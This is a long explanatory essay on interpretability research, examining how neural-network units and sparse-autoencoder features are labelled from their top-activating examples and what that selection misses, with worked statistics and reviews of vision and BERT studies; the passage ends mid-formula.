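# Explaining AI models by their most extreme examples, and what that selection leaves out

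## How extreme examples are used to explain a model

An AI model such as a chatbot or an image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps whose numerical settings, often billions of them, are learned in training. Because nobody writes those settings by hand, nobody knows in advance what a given part of the network does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and one of its most common methods is to look at extreme examples. A researcher picks a part of the model, runs a large collection of inputs through the model, and looks for what the inputs that activate that part most strongly have in common. If the top twenty sentences all mention bridges, the researcher labels the part "bridges".

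A *unit* is any part of a model that gives one number per input, and that number is the unit's *activation*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes single neurons, channels of an image model, and directions, meaning weighted sums of many neurons. A unit *fires* when its activation is above zero. Its *top-activating examples* are the inputs in a chosen corpus (a collection of texts or images) on which its activation is highest.

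Two other lines of research work in a similar way. In training-data attribution, researchers look for the training examples that led to a model's answer. They score each example by its *influence*, which is how much the model's loss (its error) on one test input would change if that example had more or less weight. They often estimate this with influence functions. In preference analysis, researchers study pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. A pair's *margin* is the difference between a model's scores for the two responses, or between a feature's values on them.

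Mostly different people work on each of these problems, but they use nearly the same procedure. They score every item, sort the items by score, keep the top few and describe what they have in common. Only the type of item and the way of scoring it differ between fields.

The items at the top usually share more than one property, so a name based on them can be wrong. *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Nick Cammarata and co-authors, gives an example. One of the classifier's neurons responds to curves, and many of the images that excite it most are pictures of clocks, because clocks have clear curves. Someone who saw only those images might well call it a clock detector.

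### Sparse autoencoders, and the case for starting at the top

In recent work on language models, many of the units come from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). While a model reads a text, its internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word) is a long list of numbers. An SAE is a small second network that approximates this list as a weighted sum of a few *features* from a large learned set. Each feature has a fixed direction, and its activation is its weight in the sum. Training minimizes the squared error between the original list and the approximation, plus a penalty on total activation that keeps most features at zero most of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

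The hope behind the method is to find *monosemantic* units, which respond to one concept, rather than *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated ones. Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features by hand. They found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and that the features were much easier to interpret. But calling a feature monosemantic is a claim about everything it fires on, and the examples that activate it most strongly are a tiny part of that.

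There are good reasons for starting at the top all the same. It is cheap, since one pass through the corpus with a running list of the highest scores serves every unit at once. Strong examples are also vivid, and a reader can often name them at a glance. And most features are silent nearly all the time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the share of contexts on which an SAE feature fires at under 0.01%. Someone who read 1,000 random contexts would, about nine times out of ten, come away without a single example. (Strictly speaking, this is a reason to look only at texts on which the feature fires. It is not yet a reason to look only at the strongest of them.)

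### A feature that fires on two concepts

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 texts. Of these, 500 are about concept A, and their activations follow a bell curve with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. The other 9,500 are about an unrelated concept B, and their activations follow a bell curve with mean 4 and the same standard deviation.

If we sort the texts, the top 20 will all be about A. The cut-off is near 9.75, which is 5.75 standard deviations above the mean for texts about B, and only about one in 220 million of those texts would score that high. Taking more examples helps little. The top 100 are also all about A, and the top 500 contain only about 42 texts about B.

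So a careful reader of the top 20 examples concludes that this is a feature for A. How wrong that conclusion is depends on what the reader wants to know.

A accounts for 5% of the feature's firings. This figure is useful for guessing the subject of a new text on which the feature fires, which will be B 19 times out of 20. A's share of the total activation is 9.5%, since A contributes 500 × 8 = 4,000 and B contributes 9,500 × 4 = 38,000. This is the figure to use if later parts of the model respond in proportion to the activation, because it measures how much of the feature's output comes from A.

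A third measure is total squared activation, which puts A's share at about 17%. The average square of a quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so A contributes 500 × (64 + 1) = 32,500 and B contributes 9,500 × (16 + 1) = 161,500. Squaring matters because the SAE's training objective uses squared error. Deleting a feature with activation f from the sum adds roughly f² to that error, provided the leftover error is unrelated to the feature's direction. So 17% is approximately A's share of what the feature contributes to reconstructing the model's internal state.

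*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al.) had to make this choice for a real unit. The curve neuron it studies fires in 11% of cases, mostly very weakly, and clear-cut curves are so rare in ordinary photographs that the strong activations are invisible in a plot of how often each activation occurs. The paper then weights each activation by its size, as in the step from 5% to 9.5% above. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the neuron's output. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and to misfires on noisy images. That may be right, but 55% is still far below the share among the strongest activations, where practically everything is a curve.

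Templeton and colleagues go further and argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so a correct explanation matters most there. In the made-up example, this argument justifies giving A more weight than its 5% share, but it doesn't justify dropping B, which still makes up 83% of the total after the activations are squared. A would dominate only if weak activations had no effect on the rest of the model. With a hard threshold at 7, for instance, roughly 421 texts about A would get through and only 13 about B, so "a feature for A" would be correct for 97% of them. Finding out whether a real model has anything like such a threshold requires changing the activation and observing what the model does, because a list of examples can't show this, however it is drawn.

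Random sampling does not solve the problem by itself either. Twenty texts picked at random from the 10,000 would include one about A on average, and 36% of the time they would include none.

### Recall, precision and a clash of terms

Once somebody has written an explanation, such as "texts about A", there are two separate things to check. The *recall* of an explanation is the share of inputs activating the unit that the explanation fits. Its *precision* is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. If T is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the unit, then

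- recall = T / (number of inputs that activate the unit)
- precision = T / (number of inputs that fit the explanation)

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculated these two fractions for descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older language model. They sampled 300 descriptions from the small group that GPT-4's own check had rated best. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so even these descriptions missed, on average, half of what activated the neurons.

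Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference between precision and recall with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit in their example fires on the pets, which are the dogs and the cat. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of two thirds, while "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of one half. A very common test of explanations shows human raters the top-activating inputs and asks whether the description fits them. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this test measures only recall, so "animal" would pass it as easily as "pet".

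This score also measures recall over a small and unusual set. In the two-concept example, "texts about A" has a recall of 100% on the top 20 texts and 5% over all firings. Its precision is unknown, because it can't be worked out from the texts on which the feature fires without also knowing how many texts about A the corpus holds, and the example doesn't specify that number. If there are 1,000, and the feature fires on 500 of them, precision is 50%.

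Different authors use the same words for opposite fractions, which makes the literature harder to read than it should be. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction about the unit, while Anthropic's researchers treat the unit as a detector for the concept. Swapping these roles swaps the two fractions.

| Term | Where | What it measures | In the terms used above |
|---|---|---|---|
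| Specificity | Templeton and colleagues | how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active | recall |
| Sensitivity | Templeton and colleagues | how reliably the feature fires on text that matches the explanation | precision |
| Sensitivity | Paulo and colleagues | how many of the activating texts the explanation picks out | recall |
| Specificity | Paulo and colleagues | how well the explanation rules out texts on which the feature is silent | neither |
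| Purity | *Curve Detectors* | whether the unit lacks a meaningful second function | monosemanticity |

The fourth row needs a caution, because an explanation can have high specificity but very low precision. Paulo and colleagues report that explanations based on top examples have "higher specificity, but lower sensitivity", meaning that they are good at excluding texts where the feature is silent but miss many where it is active. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, and an explanation fits that text but also wrongly fits 1% of the others. The explanation's specificity is 99%, but its precision is about 1%.

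The vocabulary for scoring descriptions also keeps growing. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses scores for "clarity", "responsiveness", "purity", "faithfulness" and "detection". For the detection score, a language model has to judge from the description whether a text activates the feature. This score is named "eleuther_recall" in the software that the paper follows, although Paulo and colleagues, who introduced it, say it measures both precision and recall.

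### Four different errors

An explanation based on extreme examples can leave out weaker activations, depend on the corpus, miss inputs on which the unit should fire but does not, or reflect noise. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix the others.

The two-concept feature illustrates the problem of ignoring weaker activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a visual example, using images that a sampler generated for a single vision feature at rising levels of activation. At low activation, the images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no ball in sight. At high activation, every image had a conspicuous tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. This is a milder problem than the case of A and B, because the weak and strong images belong to the same sport. The example covers only one feature, so it doesn't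 show how common such shifts are.

The choice of corpus can mislead even someone who looks at every level of activation. If the 500 texts about A were removed from the collection, the top 20 would all be about B, even though the model hadn't changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a real case in which three corpora led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of one neuron in the language model BERT. A corpus can also lack any text that activates a given feature. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired. With text closer to the training data, 1% never fired.

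A unit's activating examples, weak or strong, cannot include the inputs on which it should fire but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these inputs directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 texts on which it fired, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten also activated it. They call the result *feature sensitivity*. It is a form of precision that uses texts resembling known examples instead of texts that fit a written explanation.

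Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, Tian and colleagues used human judges who didn't know which texts were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, against 83% of texts that did activate it, so the failures seem to come from the features rather than the texts. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature ("math") doesn't fire where a more specific one ("algebra") does. The 6% figure may not apply to features in general, because only about a fifth of the features that Tian and colleagues sampled passed their filters, which may favour simple features.

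When examples are sorted by a score that contains error, those whose errors inflate their scores tend to rank highest. This affects some scores more than others. A unit's activation on a given text is effectively the same every time the model runs. But a margin contains error when used to estimate how much better one response really is, and so does an estimated influence.

When an analyst picks a pair because its measured margin is large, its true margin is probably smaller. Suppose the measured margin m is the true margin t plus noise e, where t and e are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance. Because t and e have the same distribution, each accounts for half of m on average, so the expected true margin is m/2. For unequal variances, the fraction is the variance of t divided by the sum of the two variances. With 10,000 pairs and both standard deviations at 1, the top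 20 would have an average measured margin of about 4.5 and an average true margin of about 2.2.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies it in online experiments, where a company uses the same data to choose a product change and to estimate its benefit. The paper gives the general shrinkage formula behind the m/2 result and proves that it needs no further correction for selection when the true values vary from case to case along with the measurements, as t does here. On 167 real experiments with replications, a refined form of this shrinkage cut the average error of the estimates by about a fifth.

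Halving every margin leaves the order unchanged, so in this simple case the top pair is still the best guess for the largest true margin. This no longer holds when some pairs are noisier than others, because the noisy ones are overrepresented at the top. The problem is worse if the noise has a pattern. If the scoring model overrates long answers, for example, the top pairs will tend to share a difference in length, and an analyst who looks for what they have in common will report that difference as something people prefer. Measuring the chosen pairs again independently removes the error due to chance, but not a bias common to both measurements.

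## Vision units explained by the images that excite them most

A researcher can get extreme examples for a vision unit in two ways. The first is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. The second is to compute a new image that activates it even more, a method called *feature visualization*.

The case for computing an image is that photographs rarely show only one thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws and blue sky, and a viewer couldn't easily tell which feature the unit responds to. An image built up from noise should contain only what raises the activation. If it does, that solves the problem of the clocks that excite the curve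 neuron. But it still doesn't show what activates the unit weakly, because the image is designed to activate it strongly.

### How feature visualization works

The procedure starts with an image x of random noise. A program computes the unit's activation a(x) and its gradient ∇a(x), which lists how much a small change to each pixel would raise the activation. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps,

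x ← x + η∇a(x),

where η is a small step size, and repeats this, often thousands of times. The name for this is gradient ascent. In most of the classifiers discussed here, a unit is a channel, which applies one detector at every position in the image and so produces a grid of numbers. Researchers average the grid to get a single activation.

Without further constraints, the result tends to be a noisy pattern that strongly excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add *regularization*, which steers the process towards readable images. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists the usual kinds. The program can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. It can also penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or produce the image with a second network that has learned what real images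 look like. These constraints make the pictures clearer, but people chose them partly because the results looked good, so some of what a viewer finds meaningful may come from the constraints rather than the unit.

Gradient ascent also climbs to a single peak, so repeated runs on a polysemantic unit may keep showing the same concept. To get more variety, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, computed several images at once and added a *diversity term* D to the objective:

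a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ) + λ·D(x₁, …, xₙ)

D is larger the less the images resemble each other, and the weight λ sets how much activation to give up for variety. If λ is too large, the images are varied but barely excite the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues chose λ separately for each unit. They raised it tenfold at a time until the synthetic images no longer excited the unit as much as the strongest photograph in the dataset, then searched back for the largest value at which they still did. The method therefore finds variety only among images that excite the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset. If the two-concept feature from the introduction belonged to a vision model, concept B would appear only if some image of B could excite the feature as much as the best example of A.

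Olah and colleagues showed photographs from across the activation range beside their synthetic images. They counted this range as an advantage of photographs, because optimization produces only extreme examples.

### Predicting which image excites a unit more

A clear picture doesn't prove that viewers understand the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured understanding by asking people to predict which of two new photographs excites a unit of InceptionV1 more. In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that excite the unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that excite it very weakly. The two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, appear in the middle. Participants choose one and say how confident they are. Guessing would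 be right 50% of the time.

The two test images are always photographs, while the references are either photographs or synthetic images. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time (±4, two standard errors) with synthetic references and 92% of the time (±2) with photographs. They also took 3.7 seconds less on average to give a correct answer with photographs. The team had included photographs only as a simple baseline and hadn't expected them to work better. Without any references, participants did little better than chance.

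In a second experiment, 23 participants answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When they saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% and 64%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than others. Units that looked especially clear in earlier publications were not significantly easier than units picked at random. This addresses a common worry that published visualizations are unrepresentative.

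Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how a unit behaves on natural images, so natural images are the right test. That seems right. But the test photographs come from the same extremes of the unit's activation range as the reference photographs, so the 92% measures how well people can match a unit's strongest images to each other. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the experiment to get the best performance possible, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme test images.

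Matching images is also easier than explaining them. Borowski and colleagues write that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and didn't know how the participants had done it.

### Testing with less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the same task on a much larger scale. They recruited more than 1,900 people online and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The responses covered 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

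With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic references did worse than photographs in every model tested with both.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task. For each unit, the top 180 photographs formed the pool of strong references, and the next 20 formed the pool of strong test images. All 200 came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs, so every strong image participants saw was in the top one in 6,400 for that unit.

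For two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, Zimmermann and colleagues then moved the test images inwards. They took the strong test image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weak one from the matching percentile at the other end. The references stayed at the extremes. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the test images became less extreme. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The team left them out of the harder tests because their scores had been fairly low even on the easiest one. (The paper plots these accuracies without printing the numbers.)

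The paper describes the first of these steps as making the task only slightly harder. That is fair in one sense, because the strong test image still excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do. But it now ranks around number 12,800 rather than in the top 200.

A unit's score on the easy test poorly predicted how far its score would fall on the harder ones, so the easy test can't identify the units whose top images also explain their moderate activations. The team mistakenly didn't use exactly the same units at every difficulty level, but the pattern was the same for the 63 units that all levels shared.

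Accuracy may have fallen because the extreme references are a poor guide to what excites the unit moderately. The choice may also be harder, however good the references, because the two test images now differ less in activation. Most likely both played a part, but the study didn't include a version of the experiment that would separate them, with references from the same percentiles as the test images.

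Zimmermann and colleagues also raise an objection to their own test. If the distribution of a unit's activations had a small separate peak at the top, the reference images might reflect one kind of behaviour and the test images another, and asking people to predict one from the other would be unfair. They reply that the activations form a single smooth distribution that tapers off, so they expect both sets of images to reflect similar behaviour. Their plots show this smooth shape for 15 randomly chosen units of GoogLeNet, which isn't one of the two models in the harder tests.

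Even for those 15 units, a single smooth peak is weak evidence of a single behaviour. If concept A's mean activation in the earlier two-concept feature were 6 instead of 8, with everything else unchanged, a plot of the activations would show a single peak, because two bell curves of equal width merge whenever their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Yet about 19 of the top 20 texts would be about A, while roughly three quarters of those near the 95th percentile would be about B.

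The objection doesn't show that the top images explain a unit well. If the unit does behave differently at the 95th percentile, the test is unfair to participants because the top images don't show what the unit does there.

### Automated versions and a later criticism

The 2023 study cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to participants, and covered only a few units per model. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers tuned to match human judgments. For each test image, the program takes the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. If the result is Δ₊ for the strongly activating test image and Δ₋ for the weakly activating one, the estimated probability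 of a correct choice is

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply σ rises. The researchers fitted α to a small sample of human scores. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

Across the units from the 2023 study, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allows. To test whether the score could predict accuracy on new units, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two models. The 236 new participants did much better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones.

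They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

The score measures whether a unit's strongest images look like each other and unlike its weakest ones. A unit can score well without doing anything sophisticated. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score was above chance before training began. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the classifier became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognize. The method also works with less extreme test images, and the researchers compare models at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, but their main results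 use the extremes.

By this measure, sparse autoencoder features averaged up to 0.92 in a ResNet-50 layer whose own channels averaged 0.85. They brought no clear improvement in a GoogLeNet layer whose channels already averaged 0.91.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticizes the earlier human studies on two grounds. First, they tested individual neurons, many of which are polysemantic, so the newer work uses SAE features instead. Second, participants can get the right answer by elimination. If all the weak references show plain blue sky, for example, someone can rule out the test image with blue sky and choose the other one without knowing what excites the unit. How often this works depends on the model, so the true chance level may be above 50% and may differ between models.

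This criticism does most damage to comparisons between models, such as the finding that GoogLeNet is the easiest to interpret. It does less to the drop within a single model, although elimination probably also gets harder when the weak test image moves away from the extreme. (Other tests avoid this particular choice: crowdworkers can score written descriptions of vision neurons, and intruder tests on text ask for the example that doesn't belong.)

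### Does a network process synthetic images like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for a reason to distrust synthetic images that doesn't depend on human viewers. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class, such as a type of animal, so what it should detect is known. If a synthetic image for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should also activate the earlier layers in a similar way to cat photographs.

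They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, synthetic images scored close to 0, which means that photographs of a class resembled its synthetic image about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

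Some difference is harmless, since a synthetic cat needn't have the colours or background of a photograph. But earlier work had found that the middle layers respond to things like parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with real cats. The result is therefore a serious problem for the claim that these images show how the network handles photographs, though it covers only the last-layer units of one network, and visualizations of units in the middle of a network might do better. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to find hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining it with other methods, including examples from the dataset. They also show that someone with access to a model can change it to make its feature visualizations misleading.

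The paper's theoretical result concerns how well a researcher can predict a unit's activation f(x) on an image x from the unit's extremes alone. The researcher knows only which images give the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, f_max and f_min, and must predict f(x) for some other image.

Guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the researcher knows only that a neural network computes f. For any rule, some network function with exactly the same extremes makes the largest error at least half the range. A second theorem shows that no rule can even reliably determine whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

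If only the highest and lowest points of a curve are marked on a graph, the curve can take almost any path between them. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it never decreases, still doesn't determine the values in between. The extremes determine those values if the function is a straight line in one variable. They also give some information if the researcher knows that the function can't be very steep, because images close to the maximum must then have high activations too.

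The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that extreme images are uninformative about the networks people actually train. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images clearly helped people predict other extreme cases. The argument also applies to photographs, because the strongest and weakest ones don't determine the activations in between either. A random sample of photographs wouldn't give a guarantee for every possible image, but it would at least be evidence about ordinary ones.

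### A separate description for each band of activation

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes what a unit does at every level of activation. Its method extends two older ones that used only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. The method needs photographs in which people have marked the regions that show each concept, such as sky or street.

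For each unit, a clustering algorithm first divides all the non-zero activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest. For each band, the method then looks for the label, made of three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose regions in the photographs best match the regions where the unit's activation falls within the band. It measures the match by *intersection over union*, the area that the two sets of regions share divided by the area that they cover together. A shortcut in the search cut the time for labelling a unit's strongest activations from more than an hour to under two minutes, which makes it practical to label all five bands.

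In the weakest band, the labels were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues then ran the method on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every band. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when the activations don't follow any particular concept.

The table gives their results for the last layer of the classifier ResNet18. Recall and precision mean the same as in the introduction, except that they count areas of images instead of whole inputs. Precision also counts only activations within the band, so a region where the unit fires more strongly or more weakly counts as a miss.

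| Band | Units with a default label | Average recall of the label | Average precision of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 54% | 34% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 16% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 22% | 18% |

The first column gives some support for ignoring activations in the weakest band, but not in bands 3 and 4, where almost every unit had a specific label. A label that covers most colours will fit almost anything, so the high recall in band 1 doesn't show that the explanations are good. Even in band 5, where most explanations of vision units come from, the best label the method could find covered only 22% of the activation on average.

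Sometimes the labels in different bands fit together. One unit responded to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. The paper calls this progressive specialization, and it resembles the tennis feature in the introduction, which activated weakly for the court and strongly for the ball. Another unit responded at different levels to windmills, closets and amusement parks, which have no obvious connection.

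After inspecting 128 units by hand, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% were polysemantic over their full range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had put the figure at 31%. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the lower bands are much more mixed than the top one, because five labels give more chances to find unrelated concepts than one does. If each band independently had a 31% chance of a mixed label, 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of units would have at least one. But the comparison does show that a unit can easily look monosemantic at its highest activations without being so overall.

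The method can only use concepts that somebody has marked in the photographs, its labels depend on where the clustering algorithm draws the boundaries, and judging whether concepts are related is subjective, as the paper acknowledges.

### Finding the patches that cause an activation

A top image can mislead even when it is a fair example of what excites a unit, because the viewer may look at the wrong part of it. This is a particular problem in vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and compute activations for each one. To label an SAE feature in such a model, researchers often look at the patches where its activation is highest. But self-attention passes information between patches at every layer, so the content that makes a feature activate on one patch may be elsewhere in the image.

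*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) proposes a method called CaFE. It starts from a patch where a feature fires and works backwards through the sparse autoencoder and the transformer, dividing credit for the activation among the patches of the original image. The result is a map of the patches that contributed most.

One feature in the CaFE study had its highest activation on a patch of bare floor. CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and in further examples the feature fired only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face. The authors named it "Despair". Someone who looked only at the most active patch could have concluded that the feature detected floors.

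To check that these maps find real causes, Han and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches from the original one at a time, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered faster when they added patches in CaFE's order than when they started with the most active patches. This held across the layers they tested, with a modest gain even for features that fire in the same place as their cause. However, the network may process a few patches on a blank background differently from a complete photograph.

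The problem seems to affect a minority of features. In each layer, the team inspected the first 100 features by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. They found very few before layer 9. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the features included abstract ones such as "three" and "knight in armour". As Han and colleagues say, this count relies on subjective judgment, and the method takes more compute than reading off activations because it needs a backward pass.

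CaFE changes which part of an image a researcher looks at, but the examples in the paper are still chosen from points of highest activation. A feature that responds to something different at lower activations could still be mislabeled, even if the explanation of its top images is precise and well tested.

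## A BERT neuron with a different meaning in each corpus

The tests with less extreme images varied how strongly an image activated a unit, but every image came from ImageNet. A unit's apparent meaning can change when the examples come from a different collection, as it did for the BERT neuron mentioned in the introduction.

The neuron is number 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences through the model and read the ones that activated the neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In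 novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

The three different labels don't rule out a broader property that covers all of them. For example, all nine sentences that the paper prints for neuron 221 name a person, a band or an organization. That could easily be a coincidence, since such names are common, especially in Wikipedia.

### A blind comparison with random directions

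To find out how common the effect is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia and the novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's output at the marker that BERT places in front of every input. This output is a vector x of 768 numbers, and a "neuron" in this study is one position in that vector.

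They also drew random directions. A random direction v gives every position a random weight, and a sentence's score on it is

v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈.

A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences had ranked highest or been chosen at random.

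| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest score on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora. The effect was weakest in the novels, where both annotators found a pattern for only three of six neurons and two of six random directions.

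These are small samples. The paper reports 25 neurons, but that is the sum of its counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6), so it appears to count a neuron once for each corpus in which it was annotated. In that case, at most five neurons appeared in all four, and the average of 2.5 is rough unless it is based on further annotations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the study also gives no confidence intervals. By a standard calculation, the margin of error on the difference between 80% and 82% is about 20 percentage points, so neurons could be moderately better or worse than random directions. The gap between either figure and 14% is far too large to be due to chance.

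### Why the random directions matter most

The top sentences for a random direction looked just as meaningful as those for a single neuron, even though a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons and there is no particular reason to think BERT uses it.

A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special, because patterns appear about as often for random directions (82%) as for neurons (80%). Random sets of sentences show a pattern only 14% of the time, but beating that baseline doesn't show that a neuron encodes a concept. It shows only that sorting by activation groups similar sentences, which sorting by a random direction also does.

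The result for random directions is a more serious problem than the changing meaning of neuron 221, because it casts doubt on each of the neuron's three descriptions. Almost any direction would have produced a similar description. If the only problem were the three meanings, a researcher could call the neuron polysemantic and list them all.

BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. A random direction may partly overlap with directions that the model uses, and the experiment shows only that ten top sentences aren't enough to distinguish a random direction from one the model uses. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported a similar result for images of handwritten digits. The images that scored highest on a random direction shared visible properties, such as a stroke in the same place, and so did the images that most strongly activated a single unit.

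### Why the top sentences look alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: each corpus occupies its own region of the space of sentence vectors, sentences close together in that space have similar meanings, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Separate regions and similar neighbours can together produce the illusion, as a map can illustrate. The ten most north-easterly houses in a country will often be in the same village, where people speak the same dialect. That doesn't make north-east the direction of that dialect, since the same compass direction leads to a different village in another country.

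The evidence for separate regions is strong. When the researchers plotted the vectors in two dimensions, each corpus formed its own cluster, and a simple linear classifier identified a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. They also compared the range of a neuron's top ten activations in one corpus with its range in another, and the two overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus must have scored higher than any sentence in the other, so a top-ten list for the combined corpora would have left out the other corpus entirely.

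To test the role of similar neighbours, they measured how close each top sentence was to the other top sentences, and how close it was to its ten nearest neighbours anywhere in the corpus. If the top ten all come from one neighbourhood, these two sets of measurements should look alike. The researchers turned them into histograms h₁ and h₂ and calculated the overlap,

L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i)),

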